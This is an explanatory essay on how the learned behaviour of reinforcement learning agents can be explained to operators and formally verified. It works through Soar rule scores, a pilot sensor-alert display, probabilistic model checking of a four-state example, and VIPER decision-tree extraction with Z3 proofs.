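# Explaining and Formally Verifying What Autonomous Agents Have Learned

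## What a learning agent acquires, and what explaining and verifying it mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Researchers have trained such agents to play games, schedule jobs, order stock for blood banks and decide when to warn a pilot about a faulty sensor. No one writes down the finished behaviour of these agents, so the people who build or supervise them have to find out afterwards what they learned.

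Explainable reinforcement learning conveys an agent's learned behaviour to a person through displays, readable approximations, summaries or accounts of single decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on the subject. Formal verification determines mathematically whether a precise statement about the agent is true. For agents that act under uncertainty, the main technique is probabilistic model checking. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), its earliest algorithms date from the 1980s, and computer scientists first wanted it for proving randomised algorithms correct.

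### Agents, states and policies

Researchers usually model the world in which an agent acts as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

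A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. A deterministic policy always picks the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic one draws its action from a probability distribution. Often the agent observes only part of the state, for example through an unreliable sensor, and the policy has to choose an action from that partial information.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a paper on an agent that orders platelets for a blood bank, introduces these ideas with a four-state model. The agent starts in state 0. State 2 is labeled "goal" and state 3 is labeled "empty", which one can picture as an empty shelf.

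| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a0 | state 1 with probability 0.7, goal with 0.3 |
| 0 | a1 | state 1 with probability 0.4, empty with 0.6 |
| 1 | a0 | goal with probability 0.8, empty with 0.2 |

Once the agent reaches the goal or the empty state, it stays there. The goal has a reward of 1. The agent has a choice only in state 0, so there are two deterministic policies, one that picks a0 there and one that picks a1.

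A learning agent does not start out with this table. It tries actions and keeps score. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a: its running estimate of the total reward that follows if it takes a in s and acts well from then on. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward from that step, s′ is the state the agent reached, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, every entry starts at zero, and the agent receives its reward when it reaches the goal. The first time it goes from state 1 to the goal, Q(1, a0) rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time it takes a0 in state 0 and reaches state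 1, it gets no reward, but Q(0, a0) rises to 0.25 because the highest entry for state 1 is now 0.5. With enough runs and a shrinking learning rate, the entries for state 0 settle at 0.86 for a0 and 0.32 for a1. An agent that chooses the action with the higher entry then picks a0.

The agent has acquired only those few numbers, and none of them stands for "empty". It avoids the empty state only to the extent that this brings reward. In larger problems, earning reward can conflict with avoiding unsafe states, and Gross notes that penalties are often not enough to capture complex safety requirements.

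### Where the learned behaviour sits

A table of Q-values works when there are only a few states. Larger agents store what they learned in other forms, and the form determines how much of it an engineer can read directly.

Some agents learn numerical scores for readable rules. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes one built in Soar, a software framework for agents that reason with if-then rules. The agent watches an aircraft's position sensors and decides whether to warn the pilot about a discrepancy. Its options, "warn" and "do not warn" at a given level of error, stay fixed. It learns a score for each from a reward of +1 when its decision matches a scripted pilot's preference and −1 when it does not. On the accompanying display, warning at low error scored 0.95 for the inertial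 sensor and −1.00 for the lidar, so someone who knows the rules can see that the agent leans toward warning in the first case and against it in the second.

Soar agents can also write new rules through a mechanism called chunking. When an agent's existing rules do not determine what to do next, it opens a subproblem (a "substate") and reasons there. Once that reasoning yields a result, chunking combines the rules that produced it into a single new rule, so the agent can skip the reasoning next time. The agent in *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) learns how to carry out new verbs this way. A new rule can take effect immediately. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) contrasts this with ACT-R, another framework of the same family, which must learn a rule several times before using it. A Soar agent's rules may therefore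 have changed slightly since an operator last studied them.

A person can understand every rule in a Soar agent and still mispredict what it will do. Soar fires all matching rules at the same time, and the agent's behaviour over time depends on how its rules interact with its surroundings.

Most current reinforcement learning stores the policy in a neural network, where there isn't even a single line to read. The platelet-ordering policy uses a small network, with three layers of 256 artificial neurons between its eight inputs and its order sizes, or roughly 140,000 weights. No weight corresponds to a rule about platelets, so an engineer who wants such a rule has to construct it from outside the network.

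### What the operator needs the knowledge for

The operator is the person who supervises, directs or takes over from the agent while it works. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites earlier work on what operators need to do, which is to follow the machine's current activity, anticipate its next action and steer it when necessary. More autonomy can make all three harder, since operators lose track of the situation and are less able to intervene when control returns to them.

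The best-documented case comes from aviation and involved no learning. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues examine MCAS, an automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down. Pulling back on the control column stops a faulty autopilot from trimming the nose down, but it does not stop MCAS, because the design disables the relevant switch while MCAS is active. The pilot may not know which system is at work and so cannot tell whether pulling back will help. The system therefore looked random to the pilot, although it was entirely predictable to its designers. The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, did not know that MCAS existed. The captain countered 21 activations in succession, then handed over control to the first officer, who did not compensate enough.

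In that case, the investigators could compare the pilots' beliefs with a specification, but a learned policy may have no such specification.

An operator who knows the agent also knows better when to rely on it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish two errors, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when its capabilities do not justify it, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. Calibrated trust matches what the automation can do. Lee and See add that trust should be specific to a function or mode rather than apply to the machine as a whole. This seems harder to achieve with a learning agent, since its competence can vary from one region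 of states to the next with no visible boundary between them.

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, treats wrong reliance as a problem of what people believe about the agent's reasoning and their own ability, and finds that reliance can increase without any increase in trust. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, will require providers to deliver high-risk systems so that human overseers can properly understand the systems' capacities and limitations and monitor their operation.

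### Four claims about an agent

Suppose the agent in the four-state model has finished learning and prefers a0. An observer might claim any of these:

- In state 0, just now, it chose a0.
- It chooses a0 whenever it is in state 0, and on about seven runs in ten it passes through state 1.
- It chooses a0 because it expects a reward of 0.86 from that action and only 0.32 from a1.
- It never reaches the empty state.

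They concern, in order, what the agent does in a particular situation, what it does in general, why it does it, and what it never does. People switch between them without noticing, though evidence for one seldom supports the next.

A log of the run is enough to show what the agent did here. A statement about the agent in general needs either a readable policy or a fair sample of situations. The "never" claim is false in this model, but an operator could easily come to believe it. The agent ends up in the empty state on 14% of runs (calculated below), so someone who watches ten runs has a 22% chance of seeing no failure. Watching more runs would lower that chance, but no number of successful runs can prove that the agent never fails.

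The claim about why an agent chooses an action is of a different kind, because agents can behave identically for different reasons. One agent may choose a0 because of its Q-values, another because a programmer fixed the choice, and a neural network because of an input that happened to coincide with state 0 during training. All of them reach the empty state equally often, and a proof about one policy holds for the others. Their different reasons lead to different behaviour once circumstances change. Gross therefore treats a verified probability of running out of stock as a description of what the policy does, and uses separate methods to find out why it places a given order.

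Claims about what the agent does in a particular situation, what it does in general, and why it does it call for explanation, which requires that a person come to understand something. A claim about what the agent never does calls for verification. The division is not perfectly sharp, since a model checker can also compute how often the agent passes through state 1. When automated flight control came into airliners, the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener found that pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing now, why, how they had got into this situation, and what it would do next. They did not ask what it would never do, which is a question for whoever has to approve the system before it flies.

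### Explanation: scope, fidelity and the mental model

A local explanation accounts for a single decision, and a global explanation accounts for the whole policy. Saulières adds an intermediate category, which explains a particular sequence of interactions between the agent and its environment, and notes that the field has no agreed classification. Explanations also differ in timing. *TREX* (2026) calls an explanation intrinsic if the designers restricted the agent from the start to a form that people can follow, such as a decision tree, and post-hoc if a separate method interprets an opaque agent after training.

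Local explanations often take a contrastive form, "Why P rather than Q?" *STACHE* (2025) uses this form on the grounds that people find it easier to grasp. For example, the agent chose a0 rather than a1 because a1 would have led straight to the empty state six times in ten. This explanation is also counterfactual because it concerns what would have happened under another action.

Any form of explanation can be wrong about the agent, and fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the agent actually does. The question comes up most for surrogates, which are simpler, readable models that engineers train to imitate a policy. One natural measure of fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action, but this can miss important differences. In the four-state model, only state 0 offers a choice of action. A surrogate that wrongly picks a1 there still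 agrees with the agent in three of the four states, so its fidelity is 75%, but its risk of ending up empty is 68%, compared with 14% for the agent. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the reader knows which states it covers and how much each one matters.

Many methods come without such a score. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) argues that global summaries that group states into clusters often come from a limited set of runs, and that there is typically no formal way to check how well they reflect the real decision process or carry over to new situations. *STACHE*, by contrast, claims complete fidelity for its local explanations, because it searches the states exactly and builds no approximation. That works for discrete environments, where a state is a combination of separate variables with definite values.

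An operator predicts an agent's behavior using a mental model, his or her own working idea of how the agent behaves, rather than the explanation itself. Barshi and colleagues describe this model as an abstraction of an abstraction, because the display and manual leave out much of the machine and the person retains only some of what they contain. The model decays without practice and suffers under stress and fatigue. An operator can thus go wrong because the explanation misdescribes the agent, or because he or she did not retain a good explanation. An explanation's persuasiveness does not show whether either has happened. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites research that found transparency can make people accept an AI's advice more readily whether or not the advice is correct.

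### Verification: temporal properties and the model checker

Model checking is an automatic, exhaustive check of whether a model of a system satisfies a temporal property, that is, a precise statement about how behaviour unfolds over time. The engineer supplies the model and the property, and the software, called a model checker, does the rest. PRISM and Storm are two widely used checkers for models with probabilities. PRISM's modelling language describes a system by commands, each with a condition and its possible outcomes. The first row of the table above becomes

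`[a0] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2);`

which reads: if the state is 0, action a0 is available and makes the next state 1 with probability 0.7 or 2 with probability 0.3.

Properties use a few temporal operators. Each is true or false of a single run, meaning one complete sequence of states.

"Eventually φ" (written ◇φ or F φ) holds if φ is true at some point along the run. The bounded version, ◇≤k φ, holds if φ is true at some point within k steps.

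"Always φ" (□φ or G φ) holds if φ is true at every point. "Never empty" is the same as "always not empty".

"φ₁ until φ₂" (φ₁ U φ₂) holds if φ₂ is true at some point and φ₁ is true at every point before that. "Eventually φ" is the special case in which φ₁ is "true".

An agent in an uncertain world can produce many different runs, so it is useful to know the probability that a run satisfies a given temporal statement. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) expresses this by putting a probability operator around the statement. P≤0.2(◇ empty) asserts that the probability of ever reaching the empty state is at most 0.2, and the checker answers yes or no. The query P=?(◇ empty) returns the probability itself. Ordinarily, "always φ" can be written as "not eventually not φ", but *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009) points out that PCTL does not allow "not" in front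 of a statement about runs. Instead, one calculates the probability of "always φ" as 1 minus the probability of "eventually not φ".

To check a policy, the checker first lets it make every choice. What remains is the induced Markov chain, in which only chance is left. For the policy that picks a0, state 0 now leads to state 1 with 0.7 and to the goal with 0.3, and a1 has dropped out. Write x₀ for the probability of eventually reaching "empty" from state 0, x₁ for the same from state 1, and so on. From the empty state the answer is 1, and from the goal, which the agent never leaves, it is 0. The other two follow from linear equations, the general method that *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) gives for "until" without a time limit:

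x₁ = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

x₀ = 0.7 × x₁ + 0.3 × 0 = 0.14

Under the policy that picks a1, the second equation changes to x₀ = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.68. The same procedure answers other queries about the two policies:

| Query | Policy with a0 | Policy with a1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually empty | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Always not empty | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Empty within one step | 0 | 0.6 |
| Not in state 1 until empty | 0 | 0.6 |

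The last row matters to an operator deciding whether to step in. Under a0, the agent always passes through state 1 before reaching the empty state, so an operator who knows this can treat state 1 as a warning. Under a1, about 88% of failures (0.6 out of 0.68) skip state 1, leaving the operator no chance to intervene.

A checker can also analyze the MDP before a policy fixes the choices. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) gives two queries for this, Pmin=? and Pmax=?, which return the lowest and highest probability that any policy can produce. For "eventually empty" they return 0.14 and 0.68. Because the minimum is above zero, no policy can guarantee "never empty" here, a fact that watching the agent would not reveal. The risk that remains under a0 comes from the environment, so further training cannot remove it. An engineer has to either change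 the system to reduce the risk or accept a weaker property such as P≤0.2(◇ empty), which the a0 policy satisfies.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) says that probabilistic model checking gives guarantees "for all possible events in the system". This is right as long as "the system" means the model. If the chance of going from state 1 to the empty state is 0.2 in the model but 0.3 in reality, the a0 policy fails with probability 0.21, even though the proof of P≤0.2(◇ empty) is correct for the model. Data rarely determine such a probability exactly. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe models that represent this uncertainty, for example with a range instead of a single value. If the range for this transition were 0.15 to 0.3, the checker would compute a failure probability between 0.105 and 0.21 and could no longer certify the limit of 0.2.

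## Displaying learned rules and preferences to the operator

An agent is easiest to explain when people can read its learned knowledge directly, because an engineer can display the rules or numbers without approximating them. The pilot-warning agent that Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues built in Soar is of this kind, although its display is harder to read correctly than it looks.

### Scores attached to rules

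Soar is a cognitive architecture, meaning that it supplies an agent's memory and learning as well as its reasoning. According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), it represents most knowledge as symbol structures, with numbers attached that influence what the agent retrieves and learns. Some of its if-then rules propose actions that suit the current situation and others rate the proposals, after which Soar selects one action and carries it out. (Soar's manual calls a candidate action an "operator", which has nothing to do with the human operator.)

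In Soar, reward changes the numbers in one type of rule, which recognises a proposed action in some situation and assigns it a single number. In an example from the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of Soar's manual, the rule assigns 1.5 to a proposed move to the left when the agent is at x = 3, y = 12. Reward may later change the 1.5, but the condition stays the same, so a person who understood the rule before training can still read it afterwards.

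In the simplest design, exactly one rule matches each pair of state and action, and its number is the Q-value. Several rules can also match the same action, in which case Soar adds up their numbers. The manual works through an example in which one rule contributes 2.3 and another −1, so the Q-value is 1.3. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 1 and then chooses a next action worth 0.5. With Soar's default learning rate of 0.3 and discount factor of 0.9, the correction is

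0.3 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.3) = 0.045

Soar splits this update equally between the two rules, which now hold 2.3225 and −0.9775. The update uses Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning that uses the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available. An operator who saw only the first rule would greatly overrate the action, so a display has to show either the sum or every rule that contributes to it.

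The `print --rl` command in Soar lists each learned preference with its current value and the number of times the agent has updated it. For example, in a tutorial agent that can move left or right, the preference for moving left has a value of −0.3 after one update.

### Rules the agent writes itself

Chunking, Soar's other way of learning, turns the reasoning on a subproblem into a new rule, called a chunk. To build it, Soar traces back through the rules that contributed to the result and collects the facts about the original situation that they depended on. These facts become the chunk's conditions. Soar then replaces particular objects and values with variables wherever the reasoning would have worked for others too, and keeps any limits the reasoning imposed, such as "less than 7". In some real-world agents, according to Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, one chunk replaces hundreds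 of rule firings.

When learned rules are more general, there are fewer to read, but each one is harder to understand. The manual describes an arithmetic agent that learned 1,263 rules in version 9.4 of Soar and only 8 in version 9.6, because the newer rules are much more general. One of the older rules gives the answer 3 when a subtraction column has 0 above 7 and the next two columns have 0 and 5 on top. Its newer counterpart covers any digits that need the same pattern of borrowing, but it has more than thirty conditions. All eight rules could fit on a few pages, but a person might still struggle to predict the agent's behavior from them.

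A chunk can also behave differently from the reasoning it replaced. Suppose an agent takes an action only as a last resort, and the result is right only because everything else has failed. The chunk may lack that condition, so it can fire immediately where the agent would previously have tried something else first. An operator who knew only the original rules would not expect this. Soar can include the missing knowledge in its chunks, but this setting is off by default, as is chunking itself.

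Soar's *explain* command shows a user where a chunk, or learned rule, came from. The user picks a chunk and can then step through the rule firings that produced it, seeing which values matched and whether each condition concerned the original situation or only the subproblem. Another screen shows statistics, such as whether Soar had to repair the rule before adding it.

The documentation's example is an agent that moves blocks with a gripper. Its chunk has 14 conditions and 2 actions and summarises 5 rule firings. Roughly, when the agent is picking up a clear block and the gripper is raised, empty and above something else, the chunk moves the gripper above the block. The command prints the conditions in Soar's own notation, with numbered identifiers, so readers have to translate them into plain English themselves.

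This is a tool for people who build agents. It explains why the agent has a rule, which is useful for debugging, but an operator would more often want to know when the rule will fire next. Recording is also off by default, so someone has to switch it on before the agent learns the rule. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) note that explanations based on debugging features may suit mainly software developers, and that too much detail can delay an operator's decision at a critical moment. In their proposed design, a rover that changed its route would explain in one sentence that its sensors showed an obstacle on the way to the waypoint.

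### A display for the pilot

Ganeriwala and colleagues designed their display for the pilot of an aircraft flying over a city, where tall buildings can distort GPS readings. The aircraft has two other sources of position: a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks the aircraft's motion. The agent compares the three positions in pairs and treats the disagreement as a sensor error. What it does next depends on the size of the error:

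| Error range | Does the agent alert the pilot? |
|---|---|
| Normal | Never |
| Level 1 | Learned separately for each sensor |
| Level 2 | Learned separately for each sensor |
| Safety | Always |

The first and last rows are fixed, so feedback cannot teach the agent to stay silent about the most serious errors. The agent learns the remaining six yes-or-no choices, one for each of three sensors at each of two levels. It receives a positive reward when the pilot accepts an alert and a negative reward when the pilot rejects one.

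The pilot has the final say, except that the agent can switch from the unreliable sensor to a reliable one by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds and the error is "within a safety threshold". The paper uses nearly the same words for the range in which the agent always alerts, so the switch presumably applies only in that range. If so, it does not depend on anything the agent has learned. The team's formal analysis found a counterexample for the case when the pilot does not respond.

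The basic display is a map that marks each sensor's position, so the pilot can see an error as a distance, such as within a building, a block away or across town. A warning icon appears next to a severity bar. Each section of the bar represents an error level and is red if the agent has learned to alert at that level or green if it has learned to stay silent.

A fuller version shows positions and the target waypoint on the left, altitude and airspeed in the centre, and a vertical bar for each sensor on the right. Above each bar are the agent's scores for four options, making twelve scores in all: "Warn Low", "Do Not Warn Low", "Warn High" and "Do Not Warn High". The colour code differs from that of the basic display. Green now means no alert, white means a level 1 alert and red means a level 2 alert. A pilot used to the basic display could easily take a white section to mean that the agent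 will not alert.

The team trained the agent by introducing random sensor errors, letting it decide whether to warn, and scoring each decision +1 or −1 against the scripted pilot's preferences. In the test trials, the error grew step by step until it reached the safety range. The team then ran the trained agent in the flight simulator X-Plane. Some of these runs had no pilot input, and the agent switched sensors on its own.

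Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that the agent learned the pilot's preferences and that their design improves human-machine interaction. The trials address only the first claim. No pilot used the display to predict what the agent would do, so there is no evidence that the bars and scores improve anyone's mental model of the agent. According to Soar's *Publications*, the team also wrote a 2023 conference paper on assuring such learning systems and a 2025 journal article on their systems engineering.

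The script also made learning easier than it would be in flight. It rewarded the agent for correctly staying silent, whereas a real pilot can only accept or reject alerts that appear. In flight, once the agent stopped warning about level 1 lidar errors, it would get no more feedback on that choice and might never detect that the pilot's preference had changed. A working version would need some other way for the pilot to object when the agent stays silent.

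### Scores that contradict the preferences

The paper offers the two "Warn Low" scores, 0.95 for the IMU and −1.00 for the lidar, as examples of how to read the fuller display. It interprets the first as confidence in alerting the pilot at lower levels of error and the second as a sign that such alerts may be unwelcome. The paper also has a table of the pilot's preferences, a rule for the scripted pilot (warn if the error is 9 or more, which is where level 2 begins) and a verbal description of what the display shows. If "low" means level 1, these four don't fit together:

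| Part of the paper | IMU, low error | Lidar, low error |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted scores | Warn (0.95) | Do not warn (−1.00) |
| Table of preferences | Do not warn | Warn |
| Rule for the scripted pilot | Do not warn | Do not warn |
| Description of the display | Alerts mainly at higher errors | Alerts at levels 1 and 2 |

Both quoted scores are the opposite of what the preference table would produce. Swapping the two sensors' labels would make the scores match the table, so this may be a labelling mistake. The agent may instead have learned from a different set of preferences, or "low" may mean something other than level 1. The scripted rule doesn't show which explanation is right, because it treats all sensors alike and agrees with only two of the table's six entries.

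The slip matters, even in a conference paper, because the display is meant to show someone what the agent has learned. A careful reader with the entire paper cannot work that out from the display, and a pilot would have less information than that reader.

Suppose the table gives the agent's real behaviour and the IMU score is mislabeled. The pilot sees 0.95 for "Warn Low" and expects to hear about small IMU errors. But the agent stays silent at both level 1 and level 2, so the pilot takes its silence to mean that the IMU is working well, when the error may be anywhere below the safety range. The lidar score would mislead in the other direction, because the pilot expects no alert at low error and would take one to mean that the lidar is further off than it is.

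If the scores are right instead, the agent has learned the opposite of the pilot's preferences as listed in the table. The pilot could then use the display to catch the mismatch, but a pilot who assumed that the system had adapted to his or her wishes might not check.

Even if the paper contains no error, a pilot could also misread the scores. They show only how welcome a warning would be, so a healthy lidar could have a score of −1.00. But because they appear above bars labeled with sensor names, on a screen meant to help the pilot judge sensor reliability, a pilot could easily conclude that the IMU is 95% reliable and that the lidar has failed.

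### Whether a score is a confidence

Ganeriwala and colleagues call the scores "the agent's confidence" in its decisions. In Soar, as in Q-learning generally, each score estimates future reward. Whether it can also be called confidence depends on how the reward works and how much experience the estimate is based on.

The score can reasonably be called "confidence" if each decision stands alone, so that only the immediate +1 or −1 counts. If the pilot approves of a warning with probability p, the average reward for warning is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A score that had settled at 0.95 would then correspond to approval 97.5% of the time, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by confidence. A pilot who read 0.95 as 95% would be slightly off, but reading 0 as "no chance" would be a much larger error, because 0 corresponds to approval half the time.

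A score of 0 can mean either that many responses have cancelled out or that the agent has never tried the option. A high score is also a poor measure of confidence, because with Soar's default learning rate of 0.3, the latest response always accounts for 30% of the new value. From a starting value of 0, eight approvals in a row would bring the score to 0.94 and a ninth to 0.96. A single rejection would then take a score of 0.95 down to about 0.37.

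The score doesn't give the probability that the agent will warn, either. During training, Ganeriwala and colleagues tried several ways of choosing between options, including the Boltzmann rule, which picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature T determines how strongly the agent favours the higher score. With the same displayed scores of 0.95 for "warn" and −0.95 for "do not warn", the agent warns 87% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at 0.25.

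"Expected approval" would be a more accurate label than "confidence". Better still, the display could show the record itself, for example "you accepted 39 of 40 warnings", which gives the same 97.5% and also shows the pilot how many warnings it is based on. Soar already counts the updates, so a designer would only need to store the responses.

### When direct display is enough

For this agent, the pilot hardly needs the scores. Six yes-or-no choices allow 64 alerting policies, and a grid of three sensors by two error levels, with "alerts" or "silent" in each cell, would show which one the agent has learned. The pilot would also need to know the fixed rules, which are that the agent always alerts in the safety range and can switch sensors after five seconds. Six switches that the pilot sets before take-off could even replace the learning. Learning is worthwhile only if pilots prefer responding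 to alerts over setting switches, or if they don't know their preferences in advance.

The grid works because there are few learned quantities, the pilot knows what each one means, and the pilot can read each cell independently of the others. "Level 1", for example, means little until the pilot can connect it with a distance on the map. The agent's behaviour must also not change much between one look at the display and the next. Soar updates its scores while the agent is running, so a pilot who relies on yesterday's grid may be wrong.

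Larger agents soon fail these conditions, even if every rule in them is readable. Soar's manual gives the example of a grid world with 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and four directions of movement. Covering it takes four million rules, each as plain as the one about moving left from x = 3, y = 12. Soar can save memory by waiting to create rules until the agent reaches new squares, but an operator could still face many thousands of them. Programmers can use fewer rules by letting them overlap and add up to a single Q-value, but then each rule's value no longer has a meaning of its own. The weights of the platelet-ordering network are worse in both number and individual meaning.

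## Decision trees and programs that approximate a neural policy

A neural network has no explicit rules that a person could read, so engineers build a surrogate for it, usually a decision tree or a short program. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares a quantity with a threshold (for example, whether a pole leans more than two degrees to the right), and each path ends in a leaf that specifies an action. Saulières counts 34 works that build surrogates for learned policies, half of which use trees.

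### How VIPER builds a tree

Much of this work builds on VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It needs a trained network and a simulator, and it repeats these steps for many rounds:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the states it visits. In the first round the current policy is the network, and in every later round it is the latest tree.
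2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from this pool, picking a state more often the more a wrong action there could cost.
5. Fit a new tree to the training set with a standard tree-learning algorithm.

VIPER then tests the trees from all rounds and keeps the best one. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds with 10 recorded runs in each.

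The tree has to generate its training states itself because its mistakes lead to situations the network never gets into. A tree trained only on the network's runs has no examples of how to recover from them. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained roughly 40,000 small policies to imitate networks. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, collecting states with the imitating policy worked better than copying the network's runs.

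The weight in step 4 is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected total reward if the network acts from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent takes action a first. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the expected loss from the worst mistake in s. In the four-state model, state 0 has a weight of 0.86 − 0.32 = 0.54, and the other states have a weight of 0 because the agent has no choice there. The surrogate with 75% fidelity makes its one mistake in state 0, so its fidelity under these weights is 0%.

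Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show that unweighted agreement can be badly misleading. The best policy goes left and turns off just before the end to earn the full reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with it at every step except the turn but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches a goal worth nearly as much.

The weights are somewhat crude. If two actions are almost equally good and a third is disastrous, the state gets a high weight, and training penalizes the tree as much for choosing the second-best action as for choosing the disastrous one. When a network produces action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability instead. The weight then reflects how much the probabilities of the actions differ, which may not match how harmful a mistake would be.

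### Tree sizes, scores and proofs

Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees for four tasks, including cart-pole, toy Pong and half-cheetah. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Toy Pong is a simplified game in which the ball bounces off walls and a single paddle. Half-cheetah is a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
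|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores in the first three rows are the maximum possible. The cart-pole tree has one test and two leaves. For Atari Pong, the network receives images, but the tree receives the positions and motion of the ball and paddle, which someone must first extract from the images.

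VIPER's weighting makes its trees much smaller. DAGGER, an older algorithm with the same loop but no weights, needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score in Atari Pong. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not strike the best balance between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act together.

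Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because they are easier to verify. To prove that their tree never loses at toy Pong, they would only need to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies from the new position. They wrote the game's physics and the tree as logical constraints and used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying such constraints, to look for a violation. Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Testing had not revealed this flaw, as the tree had scored perfectly in its test games.

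They also used the counterexample to repair the tree. They found a region of states where the tree took a clearly bad action and added a test at the top to override that action. With either this fix or a slightly longer paddle, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The other proofs are narrower. For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues used Z3 to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of a 200-step run, under a linear approximation of the physics. They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles back to its target position after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. So they extracted a new tree from a classical controller instead, and proved that this tree is stable near the upright position.

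For Atari Pong they had no model of the game, so they could not prove anything about winning or losing. Instead, they measured how far a state can change before the tree picks a different action. This took under three seconds for each of five states. On a comparable neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of these states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

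### Which policy the engineers deploy

These proofs apply only to the trees. The toy Pong network did not have the flaw that Z3 found in its tree, and Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had other flaws. So a flaw in the tree is not evidence of a flaw in the network, and repairing the tree does not change an agent that still runs on the network.

If the tree only explains the network, the network still chooses the agent's actions, and each disagreement between the two is an error in the explanation. A proof about the tree is then at best weak evidence about the agent. If the tree replaces the network, the proof holds for the agent, within the limits of the model, and the engineer needs to check only whether the tree performs well enough, not how closely it matches the network. A proof also holds for the agent if engineers train its policy in readable form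 from the start, which may not involve a network at all. Saulières counts 54 works of this kind. Because the same tree can serve as an explanation or a replacement, operators learn little from a paper that reports a "verified, interpretable policy" unless it specifies which policy will run.

A tree that only explains the network can still help engineers test it. *ORCAID* (2026) extracts small sets of rules from agents with continuous actions, such as how hard to push. It then mirrors a rule, turning a rule for leaning left into one for leaning right, and makes the agent follow the mirrored rule instead of the network's choice. If the score rises, the network had a weakness in that situation. This evidence comes from running the modified agent, so it holds even if the original rule described the network badly.

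Replacing a network with a decision tree can reduce performance. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) turned ten networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On simple tasks the trees did about as well as the networks; in cart-pole, the tree scored 488 points and the network 500. On half-cheetah the tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and on a simulated walking robot 1,815 against 3,917. In one version of a moon-landing task the tree did better, with 233 points against 149, possibly because the network had overfitted. The higher score is an advantage if the tree will be deployed, but such a large difference means the tree cannot be a very accurate description of the network.

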